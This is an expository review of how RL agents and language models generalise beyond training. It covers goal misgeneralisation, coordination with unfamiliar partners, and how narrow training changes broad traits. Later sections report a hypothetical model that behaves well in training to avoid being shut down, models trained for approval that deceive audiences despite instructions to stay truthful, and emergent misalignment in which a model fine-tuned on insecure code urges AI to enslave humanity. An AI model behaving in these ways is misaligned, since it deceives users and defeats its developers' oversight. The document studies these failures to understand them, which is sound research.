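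Evidence that distinguishes two rules may even appear in training and have little effect. In another of their games, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields, which are worth no points in themselves. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they mostly collected shields. In 200-step episodes, these agents destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They had earned points for eating apples in training, but a rule that overvalued shields had lost them few points. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem, because the agents then spent time in a world without monsters.

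### A thousand scenarios

Rules that differ in important ways may earn almost the same reward. Suppose a designer trains the shop assistant on 1,000 scenarios. In 990 of them, the true answer is also the one the customer would like to hear, and in the other 10 it isn't. Graders reward the true answer in seven of those 10 and the pleasing answer in three, perhaps because the customers in those three are upset and the graders feel sorry for them.

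An assistant that is always truthful scores 997, earning reward in the 990 scenarios where the truth pleases the customer and in the 7 correctly graded conflicts. One that always pleases the customer scores 993, earning reward in the same 990 scenarios and in the 3 misgraded conflicts. Their average rewards differ by only 0.4 percentage points. An assistant that is truthful unless the customer is upset scores 1,000 if the customer is upset in all 3 misgraded conflicts and in none of the other 7. Upset customers in the 990 other scenarios don't affect its score, because the truth pleases them there.

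| Rule | Three conflicts misgraded | All conflicts graded for truth | Conflicts left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 997 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Please the customer | 993 | 990 | 990 |
| Be truthful unless the customer is upset | 1,000 | 997 | 990 |

If the designer leaves out the scenarios where the rules conflict, all three rules get full marks on the remaining 990, as with the coin that always lay at the end of the level. If the graders make their three mistakes, the rule that scores best is one that nobody intended. If an assistant learned that rule, the cause would be a wrong reward rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the graders would still approve of how it treats customers who are upset.

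Suppose the shop then deploys the assistant on a complaints line, where 300 of 1,000 customers are wrong about their warranties and 200 of those 300 are upset. The truthful assistant corrects all 300 customers, the pleasing one confirms all 300 false claims, and the one with the perfect training score confirms 200.

A large model tracks so many features of a conversation that one could match the three mistakes by chance. If a model tracks 1,000 yes-or-no features, each independent of the others and present half the time, the chance that a given feature appears in the three misgraded conflicts and none of the other seven is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 62%. Ten conflicts are therefore too few to rule out accidental exceptions. A hundred would rule out nearly all of them, but would not remove an exception that graders make consistently.

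### The argument that training cannot settle the rest

From examples like these, one can argue that training cannot fix behaviour outside the training distribution at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Training selects a policy by its scores on the training scenarios.
2. Policies that behave identically in those scenarios get identical scores.
3. For any scenario outside training, some policy behaves well throughout training and badly in that scenario.

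Training scores alone therefore cannot rule out bad behaviour in a new scenario. More training on the same scenarios does not help, because the policies that would act differently in the new scenario already act the same way in all of the training ones. Adding the new scenario to the training set determines behaviour in that scenario, but not in others that remain untrained.

Policies that behave identically in training earn identical scores. A network flexible enough to hold a conversation can also represent a great many exceptions, so a badly behaved policy that fits the training data almost certainly exists. But which policy training reaches depends less on these scores than on the network's starting weights, its architecture and the learning algorithm. Together these create an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some of the rules that fit the data rather than others. Shah and colleagues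 write that such biases will typically make either the intended goal or the misgeneralised one much more likely in practice.

A toy calculation illustrates how an initial bias toward a good rule can outweigh a few grading errors under weak training but not under stronger training. Each rule has a starting weight for how readily the network would learn it, and training multiplies that weight by e^β for every point the rule scores, with a larger β representing stronger training. If two rules tie, their starting weights decide between them. In the example with misgraded conflicts, the rule with the exception for upset customers scores three points more than plain truthfulness. Suppose truthfulness starts with 100 times the weight. With β at 1, the rule with the exception gains a factor of e³, about 20, and truthfulness still has about five times its weight. With β at 2, the factor is e⁶, about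 403, and the rule with the exception ends up with about four times the weight of truthfulness. Real networks do not weigh whole rules against each other in this way.

But a bias can favour a rule the designer does not want. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that use simpler features than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. In one of their games, agents earn reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, and the agents learned to gather keys. When keys became plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the reward did not depend on whether they followed its colour or its shape. When offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they went to the gem in 89%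 of 102 trials, so colour influenced their choice more than shape did.

Unlike these agents, which learned from scratch, a language model starts reward training with patterns already learned from a vast amount of text in which people tell the truth, flatter, lie and get found out. Rewarding truthful replies may therefore strengthen honesty in general, or the tendency to act as an honest character, rather than truthfulness in the warranty cases alone. This is a good reason to doubt that the model's behaviour outside training is arbitrary. But the same text also contains people who are honest only when somebody can check, and a model can learn that pattern too. Experiments are needed to determine which pattern the reward strengthens.

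Shah and colleagues' most serious case is a model that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it knows that its developers may otherwise shut it down. It would score the same in training as a model with the intended goal. Shah and colleagues accept that guarantees of complete robustness may be impossible, but argue that this model, unlike an innocent one, knows that its developers would object. Tools that examine a network's internal computation might reveal that knowledge, and developers could then select on more than outward behaviour. They also say that many of their examples were built to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples give little information about how often it happens.

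### How many scenarios are enough

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's performance on its training levels and on new levels from the same generator. They trained agents on sets of different sizes and gave every agent the same total practice, 256 million steps. These are the results for the better of their two main network designs:

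| Levels in training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

A game-playing agent trained on 100 levels nearly memorised them and failed a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between performance on training levels and new ones nearly vanished. In a maze game, the gap was still about 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at around 128,000. Sets of scripted social scenarios are usually far smaller, although a pretrained language model should need fewer examples than a network that starts with random weights.

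An agent can close the gap without learning the right goal. In Cobbe and colleagues' new levels the coin still lay on the far right, so a policy of running right could solve nearly all of them. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, six times as many as the largest fixed set in the table, and their agents still ran past the coin. Training on more scenarios from one generator makes an agent better at the kind of scenario that generator produces. Designers can separate two rules only by varying the feature on which they differ, and a few thousand levels that varied the coin's position did more to teach agents to seek the coin than the rest of the set.

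### When asking beats knowing

Cobbe and colleagues also found that adding randomness to the agent's actions during training improved its performance on new levels more than several standard methods for reducing memorisation. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why varied behaviour can help. An agent that has seen too few situations may be unable to interpret what it observes, even when all the relevant information is there. For that agent, the task is only partly observed.

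In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which marks the right enclosure unambiguously. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so RL trains it to use the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos, even though it worked less well in every training zoo.

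Formally, let D be everything the agent has learned about its training situations, and let M range over the environments that are still compatible with D. If the prior over environments is right, the expected return of a policy π at test time is

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

The agent should act as though it had been placed in one of these environments at random without being told which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem that is partially observed because the agent is uncertain which environment it is in. The best policy generally has to depend on what has happened so far in the episode. It may even include actions, such as looking through windows, that would not be the best choice in any one environment.

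One experiment used pictures of clothing. An agent guesses what a picture shows, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right. A standard RL algorithm learned to give one answer per picture, so when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the wrong answer. An agent that ruled out failed guesses scored the same in training and better on new pictures. Suppose an agent thinks a picture has a 64% chance of being a shirt and a 36% chance of being a coat. If it tries "shirt" and then "coat", it loses 0.36 points on average. An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by guessing in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It then says "shirt" 57% of the time and loses 0.96 points on average. An agent that always says "shirt" will be wrong in 36% of cases, and in those it loses a point at every step until the episode ends.

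Suppose the shop assistant earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.05 for first asking the customer for an order number, which always resolves the question. It reads every entry in the training records correctly, so asking only lowers its score, and RL trains it not to ask. At a new shop with an unfamiliar record format, it reads 80% of entries correctly. Asking first would earn 0.95 points and answering at once would average 0.8, but the assistant has learned never to ask. Gopher had the opposite habit and asked for numbers it already had. In both cases, the training examples never varied in whether a question was needed.

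As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them so that any action favoured by at least one policy remained possible. This method clearly beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth, with 200 training levels per game. According to their analysis, adding randomness can fail badly if it ignores what the agent is unsure about. Shah and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for goals, which is to keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a human when they disagree. The three rules for the shop assistant give different replies to an upset customer with a false claim, so that case would go to a person. If the method requires unanimity, it may send people far too many cases.

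### Robustness and causes

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with many kinds of change must have learned something about what causes what. Their agent makes one decision and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The world then changes through interventions, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. If the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions on individual variables, then in almost all cases its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. If it loses at most a small amount δ compared with the best choice, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these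 changes.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an assistant gains 1 point for confirming a true claim, loses 1 for confirming a false one and gets 0 for declining to comment. Customers' claims are normally true with probability p, but an experimenter makes a share q of them false. Confirming is then worth (1 − q)(2p − 1) − q on average, so an optimal assistant that knows about the change stops confirming when q reaches (2p − 1)/(2p). If it stops at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. With enough experiments of this kind, the experimenter can recover a whole network of causes.

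An assistant trained on scripted scenarios needs to learn more than the correlations in the data to adapt to new situations. For example, customers who sound sure may usually be right because they are reading from a receipt. An assistant that relies on their tone does well until a consumer website advises everyone to sound sure. An assistant that has learned that the receipt explains both the tone and the accuracy can adjust. Richens and Everitt point out that training data often fit several causal structures equally well, so an agent must also work out which one is correct to adapt well.

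The theorem applies only under narrow conditions. It excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment and thereby the payoff. Most social behaviour is of this kind, because a reply affects what the other person does next. The theorem also assumes that the payoff is fixed and known. An assistant with a perfect causal model of its customers could use that model to inform them or to please them. The theorem therefore describes what an agent must know to be robustly competent, but does not show that such an agent has the intended goal.

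### Varied crowds and varied methods

Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, note that developers trained and tested prominent systems for robots that move among people in the same small simulated setting, with five pedestrians in a circle four metres in radius. All the pedestrians followed one algorithm, ORCA, which avoids collisions on the assumption that everybody else uses it too. When Sigal and colleagues tested three such systems in spaces about twice as large or twice as crowded, the success rates of all three fell significantly.

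They then retrained the systems in several ways. In one, some pedestrians followed ORCA and others followed Social Force, a model in which people move as if goals attracted them and other people repelled them. Another used a curriculum of 5,000 episodes in the circle, then 5,000 in a square where some pedestrians stopped and became obstacles. A third combined the two. They report that curriculum training generalised better than earlier methods. Switching between circle and square at random in every episode generally gave worse results than the fixed order, so the order of scenarios can matter as well as their range. Both pedestrian models are simplifications, so success with a mixture of them does not establish that the systems would succeed with people.

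For language models, much of the debate has been about the training method. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL on tasks that included navigation from images. When the researchers changed a task's rules or visual appearance, models trained with RL performed better, while those trained with SFT appeared to have memorised the training rules. RL may generalise better because it rewards any answer that gets the right result, however the model words it. SFT was still needed first to make the model's output format stable enough for RL to work.

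*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the difference but questions whether the training method causes it. The paper looks for the explanation in the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's outputs than after RL. The claim in the 2025 title is therefore too strong as a general rule.

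The comparison also provides little evidence about goals, because it used tasks with checkable results, where better performance under new rules shows mainly that competence carried over. The CoinRun agents learned through RL with a correct reward and still pursued the wrong goal. In the thousand-scenario example, RL would reward the exception for upset customers, while SFT on truthful example replies would not teach it.

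### Broadening the training set

A 2026 proposal would broaden the scenarios that developers use to align language models, since variety helps when it covers the right features. Developers have trained models largely on chat and modest agent tasks, hoping that good behaviour there carries over to higher-stakes decisions. They would instead generate many scenarios about those decisions, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power, or how to reason about one's own goals. They would also vary features that should make no difference, such as setting, length and incidental detail. The added scenarios would be a small proportion of the total, so the extra cost could be low. Anthropic and other developers have already experimented with more varied training environments.

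The CoinRun result gives this idea some support, since varying 2% of levels made a large difference. But Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues regard knowing what to vary as the core difficulty, because any feature that stays fixed throughout training may turn out to matter. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange the social life of a user who always meets her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants, or to arrange what she prefers. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training scenarios.

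A further objection is that broader training leaves fewer tests. Good behaviour in a scenario about evading human control is evidence that training generalised only if the model has not trained on that scenario. Once the developers train on it, a pass shows only that the model fits its training set. Suppose they write 40 kinds of high-stakes scenario, train on 30 and hold back 10. The model fails on three of the ten, and they add those three to the training set. The next model passes all ten, but only seven are still tests, and the first model had already passed those seven. The developers need new kinds of scenario to find out whether the new model has learned a better rule or just three more cases, and the people who would have to write them are usually the same people who failed to think of them earlier.

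## Behaviour with unfamiliar partners

A designer can make a situation new by changing the other participants while keeping the task the same. An agent that works smoothly with its training partners may have learned a convention, meaning behaviour that works because the partner shares it, such as driving on the left. Or it may have a cooperative disposition, a tendency to choose what is good for both sides whatever the partner's habits. It may also have learned to read its partners and adjust to them, which it can do to help or exploit them. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by looking at the agent's score with familiar partners, so they pair it with strangers.

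### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking. If they pick the same one, they score its value, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents usually train by self-play, in which the partner is a copy of the agent or learns alongside it. Agents trained this way settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, because matching on one of those gives the highest score. But two agents that trained separately pick the same one only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the highest score with a familiar partner would never select it.

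Both players get the same reward, so selfishness plays no part in this failure. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, keeps the shared reward and changes the training partner. Self-play looks for policies π¹ and π² that maximise the expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as a reshuffling of the nine identical levers. An agent that favours the third lever now meets a partner whose favourite could be any of the nine, so it averages 0.11 in training too. The tenth lever keeps its place in every reshuffling, so choosing it earns 0.9 and training selects it.

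### Hints that only one partner understands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can give a hint that identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The team earns a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and the game ends after three mistakes. Agents that train together develop conventions that give hints extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left".

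Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods. The first was SAD, a strong self-play method. The other three added to SAD either other-play (with the card colours reshuffled), an extra task of predicting which cards are playable, or both. Each agent then played with the other eleven trained with the same method.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
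|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column varies too little to predict the second. In one pair of SAD agents, the first gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Predicting playable cards helped slightly more than other-play did, which Hu and colleagues explain by saying that it encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals. Other-play does not prevent every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are reshuffled.

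A small bonus can decide which convention a pair adopts. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with other-play tend to rely on number hints. To make an agent rely on colour hints instead, the researchers gave it an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint. Designers of social scenarios may also favour one convention by accident when a rubric gives a point for one particular way of being helpful.

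Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club. People averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random seed used in training. Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners that share its training method and network design can therefore greatly overestimate how well it plays with people.

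### Strange partners or strange kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why unfamiliar players cause more trouble in cooperative games than in competitive ones. An agent benefits if its chess opponent plays worse than it expects, but if a teammate does something unexpected, both lose. They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points.

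One study recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two models to imitate human play, each on a different half of the recordings. One model served as a training partner and the other as the unfamiliar partner in the test. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the test model. Agents trained with the first model did much better with the test model than the self-play agents did.

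The pattern was weaker with 60 real users. The agent trained on the human model scored higher than the other agents in three of the five kitchens and about level with the best of them in the other two. These results exclude 41 games, including some in which people got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues guess that real people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the self-play agents' behaviour, which the human model could not do.

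Some of these habits looked like conventions. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for the person to deliver the soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given part of the task, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

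An agent can also fail with a stranger because the stranger leads it into states it has never seen. Carroll and colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation of their results, partly because planning programs, which can cope with any state, showed the same broad trend. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *OvercookedV2*, using agents trained with RL. They trained ten agents separately, let them play together, and saved every tenth state. The agents then resumed self-play, starting each episode from one of the saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. No agent ever trained with another, so no two could agree on a convention.

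| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, strangers | With saved states, own partner | With saved states, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

There was almost no gap in two of the kitchens. In the other three, practice in unfamiliar states removed between 40% and 87% of the gap, so a large part of what had looked like clashing conventions was a loss of competence. However, the states used for practice were saved from games among the same agents that later met in the test. A designer who does not know the future partners cannot collect such states.

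Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which conventions do matter, because only one cook could see which recipe to make and the other had to prepare it. Agents trained by self-play invented signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen they averaged 154 points with their own partner and −55 with strangers, because wrong dishes lost points. Saved states raised the score with strangers only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and their earlier versions, reached 46 with strangers but only 64 with its own partner. The kitchen had a button that revealed the recipe to both cooks for a small deduction in points, which would have worked with any partner. Self-play gave the agents no reason to use it, because they could signal to each other without losing points.

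Saved states did help in a kitchen task where the first cook reveals the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot, raising scores with strangers from 36 to 112. An action whose meaning is clear from the action itself depends less on prior agreement than an invented signal does.

Another remedy is to train the agent on many conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately varied conventions scored higher than the average people reached with an expert human partner. People followed different conventions, and the agent did well both because its training had covered several of these and because it coped better when people departed from them.

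Training partners may vary in how they play but still all pursue the same goal. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions gathers only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. The agent's training partners are self-play agents, which learn to cook whatever earns points, so they are unlikely to include one that avoids onions.

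### The Melting Pot protocol

Hanabi and Overcooked reward all players equally. Most social situations mix shared and conflicting interests, and a stranger there may be unhelpful on purpose. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, offer a standard test for such situations. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a substrate, their term for the physical part of the world, with its map, objects and rules. One substrate is Cleanup, the game described earlier in which somebody has to clear waste before apples can grow.
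2. They train a group of agents on the substrate, for a billion steps in their own experiments. These are the focal agents, whose behaviour the test measures.
3. Separately, they train a background population of bots, usually by rewarding each bot for a specified behaviour. One Cleanup bot clears waste only when others do. The researchers check every bot in 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that don't behave as specified. The focal agents never meet the bots in training.
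4. They fill the game's places with a mixture of focal agents and bots, and nobody learns any further.

The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. If c_i is 1 when a focal agent holds place i and 0 when a bot does, and m is the number of focal agents, it is

(1/m) · Σ c_i · E[R_i]

where R_i is the total reward of the player in place i. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, so the test measures whether their way of cooperating survives a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority, and often have to notice the bots' conventions and follow them. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

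The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues scaled the scores for each scenario from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. For comparison, they included an agent that acts at random and "exploiters", which trained directly on the test scenario.

### When generosity scores badly

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three RL algorithms. V-MPO, a recent general-purpose method, scored highest on average, followed by OPRE, a method designed for games with several agents, and A3C, an older standard method. V-MPO's lead came from competitive games, and the three did about equally well in games where interests were mixed. None learned the cooking games well enough to beat random play, even with their training partners.

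Each algorithm also had a prosocial version, whose agents shared their rewards equally during training. Overall, these agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones. In a stag hunt, for example, prosocial OPRE and A3C agents matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play among strangers. A stag hunt rewards cooperation only if the partner cooperates too. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 4, cooperating alone gives 0, and defecting gives 2 whatever the partner does. If a share p of partners cooperate, cooperating earns 4p on average, so it is better than defecting only when p is above one half. The prosocial agents had trained with partners that always cooperated, so they had no chance to learn what to do when most partners defect, and defectors took advantage of them.

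These agents may have learned only the act of cooperating, because it was never a mistake with any of their training partners. The evidence fits equally well with a more complex explanation, that they had a cooperative disposition but lacked the skill to use it selectively.

Cleanup gave the opposite result. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play, because a selfish agent gains nothing directly by clearing waste. Even the exploiters, which had trained on the test itself, did poorly. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances.

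The main score also counts only what the focal agents earn, so it favours an agent that exploits generous bots over one that treats them well. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured the bots' rewards too. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents, except in the cooking games and some chemical-reaction games, where prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work. Designers who want an assistant to benefit the people around it should care about the bots' rewards at least as much as the main score.

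In one of the chemistry games, some OPRE agents also came to depend on their partners in a different way, by specialising in part of the work and relying on others to do the rest. OPRE agents scored well there in training and in most tests, but badly when copies of a single agent filled every place.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 test scenarios. Its main change to the protocol is to give players different roles, with different observations and actions. Researchers train agents for each role, then test them in combinations of roles and bots that were unknown during training. For example, in a game where players must agree on a concert but prefer different ones, some agents train as Bach fans and others as Stravinsky fans. The benchmark also uses three training runs per substrate, up from one in the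 first version. For several two-player games, it trains a group of four or five agents, so each agent learns with more than one partner.

### Learning to respond to different partners

If prosocial agents fail because they have met only cooperators, training with more varied partners might teach them when to cooperate. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* tests this with partners that differ in how much they value others' rewards. The researchers trained four bots with orientations from mildly competitive (−15°) to strongly prosocial (75°), then stopped their learning. A new agent, rewarded only for its own points, trained against all four. It then played with unfamiliar partners from Melting Pot 2.0, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, which copy their partner's last move.

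In the stag hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome, it learned to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Against a cooperator, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3, while against a defector, cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 0. In both games, the same training method taught the agent to read its partner and respond in the way that improved its own score, whether that meant returning cooperation or exploiting it.

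The skill made little difference to the test results. In the stag hunt, the agent scored 0.876, compared with 0.856 for an agent trained the same way against selfish bots. In Chicken, it scored 0.696, compared with 0.745. Each figure comes from three training runs, so the 0.02 lead in the stag hunt is weak evidence that varied partners help.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent learned to defect against everyone. Each training bot either cooperated or defected regardless of what its partner did, and defection is the best reply to both. Against tit-for-tat, however, constant defection earns fewer points than cooperation. With the payoffs in this study, ten rounds of mutual cooperation would earn 30 points, while ten rounds of defection would earn 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The agent needed to learn that a partner's cooperation can depend on its own moves,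 but none of the training bots behaved this way.

### Taking cues from experts

An unfamiliar partner can also be a source of information. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) studied whether agents can learn to learn from others. Their agents had to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order, earning 1 point for each correct visit and losing 1.5 for each wrong one. Experts pursued their own rewards in the same world. An agent's colour changed from red to blue as it collected rewards, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

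Ordinary RL failed in this setting. The novices went to one goal, which always earned a point, and stopped. They improved only when the researchers gave them an additional task, such as predicting what they would see next, which forced them to model the experts' movements. Most novices with this prediction task outperformed the experts. They waited while an expert found the order by trial and error, leaving the expert to take the penalties for wrong guesses, and then followed that order.

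The researchers moved these agents to a version with four goals and to two larger worlds with walls, each with new experts. The agents did better than those trained alone and those trained to imitate experts. In the four-goal world and the maze, they also did better than the experts from their original training. This is good evidence of a skill that carries over when both the partners and the places are new. We can infer little from it about whether the agents are disposed to cooperate, since they let others do the exploring and gave nothing in return.

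As training went on, the novices also stopped exploring when no expert was present. Ndousse and colleagues corrected this in one agent by having it train alone in three quarters of its later episodes. It kept its ability to follow experts and did better alone than agents that had only ever trained alone. The unfamiliar partners in all three new worlds were experts worth following, so these tests do not establish that the agents could recognise bad guides. Shah and colleagues' agent had a misleading partner and followed it into repeated penalties.

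### Language models among strangers

Language models start with many human conventions, so they can at least talk to an unfamiliar partner, but it is less clear whether they can cooperate with one. A 2024 contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS used Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations in which language models play characters and another model narrates the consequences. Entrants built agents that had to achieve mutual gains in situations such as haggling and collective action, and the organisers tested them on situations and partners the agents had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports large gaps between the agents' abilities and those needed for reliable cooperation, especially in situations that called for persuasion or enforcing a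 norm. The contest compared ways of building an agent around a model, so its results are better evidence of how hard such tests are than of what reward training teaches.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using one of several rewards. A utilitarian reward added up both players' points, and a deontological one penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Moral rewards could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the strategies carried over to other games with two players and two moves.

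These new games have nearly the same format as the training game, so a model could do well in many of them by repeating the move that training had favoured. Games in which that move lowers the total payoff are the informative ones. The deontological rule forbids only one act, so under it the model may do anything to a partner who has just defected.

Role-play comes closer to the scripted scenarios that developers use for assistants. In Sotopia, two language models play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller, and a judge scores the conversation. Because a good remark can occur in a failed negotiation, *Sotopia-RL* (2025) splits the judge's score for the whole conversation into rewards for single utterances, each scored on several dimensions. The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 for achieving its character's goals on the full set of scenarios and 7.17 on the hard ones.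 Since this score measures goal achievement, a high one mainly indicates social skill. The other party and the judge are also language models, so some of the gain may come from learning what such models respond to.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows that models trained only to win approval can become more deceptive. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. In their headline results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models misled their audiences even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

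Large percentages can reflect small starting values, and simulated audiences may be easier to fool than people. Still, the direction of the change is what one would expect, because the audience could reward only what it found convincing. A model that predicts its audience's reactions well will learn when a false claim is more convincing than a true one. The shop assistant would have the same incentive if customers' ratings replaced the grader who checks the records. It would then learn which customers give higher ratings when told, falsely, that their kettle has a three-year warranty.

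## When training in one domain changes behaviour in others

If customers' ratings train the shop assistant to confirm false warranties, the model may become less truthful only in the shop, or also when it discusses medicines and mortgages. The effect would spread if the training changed a trait, which is a behavioural tendency, such as truthfulness, that appears across topics and formats. One explanation of such traits is that the language model enacts a character, called a persona, which causes its behaviour across contexts.

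One can write the hypothesis as a sum. Let a model's tendency to behave well in domain d be

B_d = T + L_d

T is common to all domains, and L_d is specific to domain d. Training a model on warranties also improves its medical advice if the training raises T, but not if it raises only the local part. Researchers can't observe T directly, but they can train a model in one domain and test it in another.

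### Insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from training models to misbehave. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing security holes that the request had not asked for. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. In reply to philosophical questions it recommended that AI enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment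 for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

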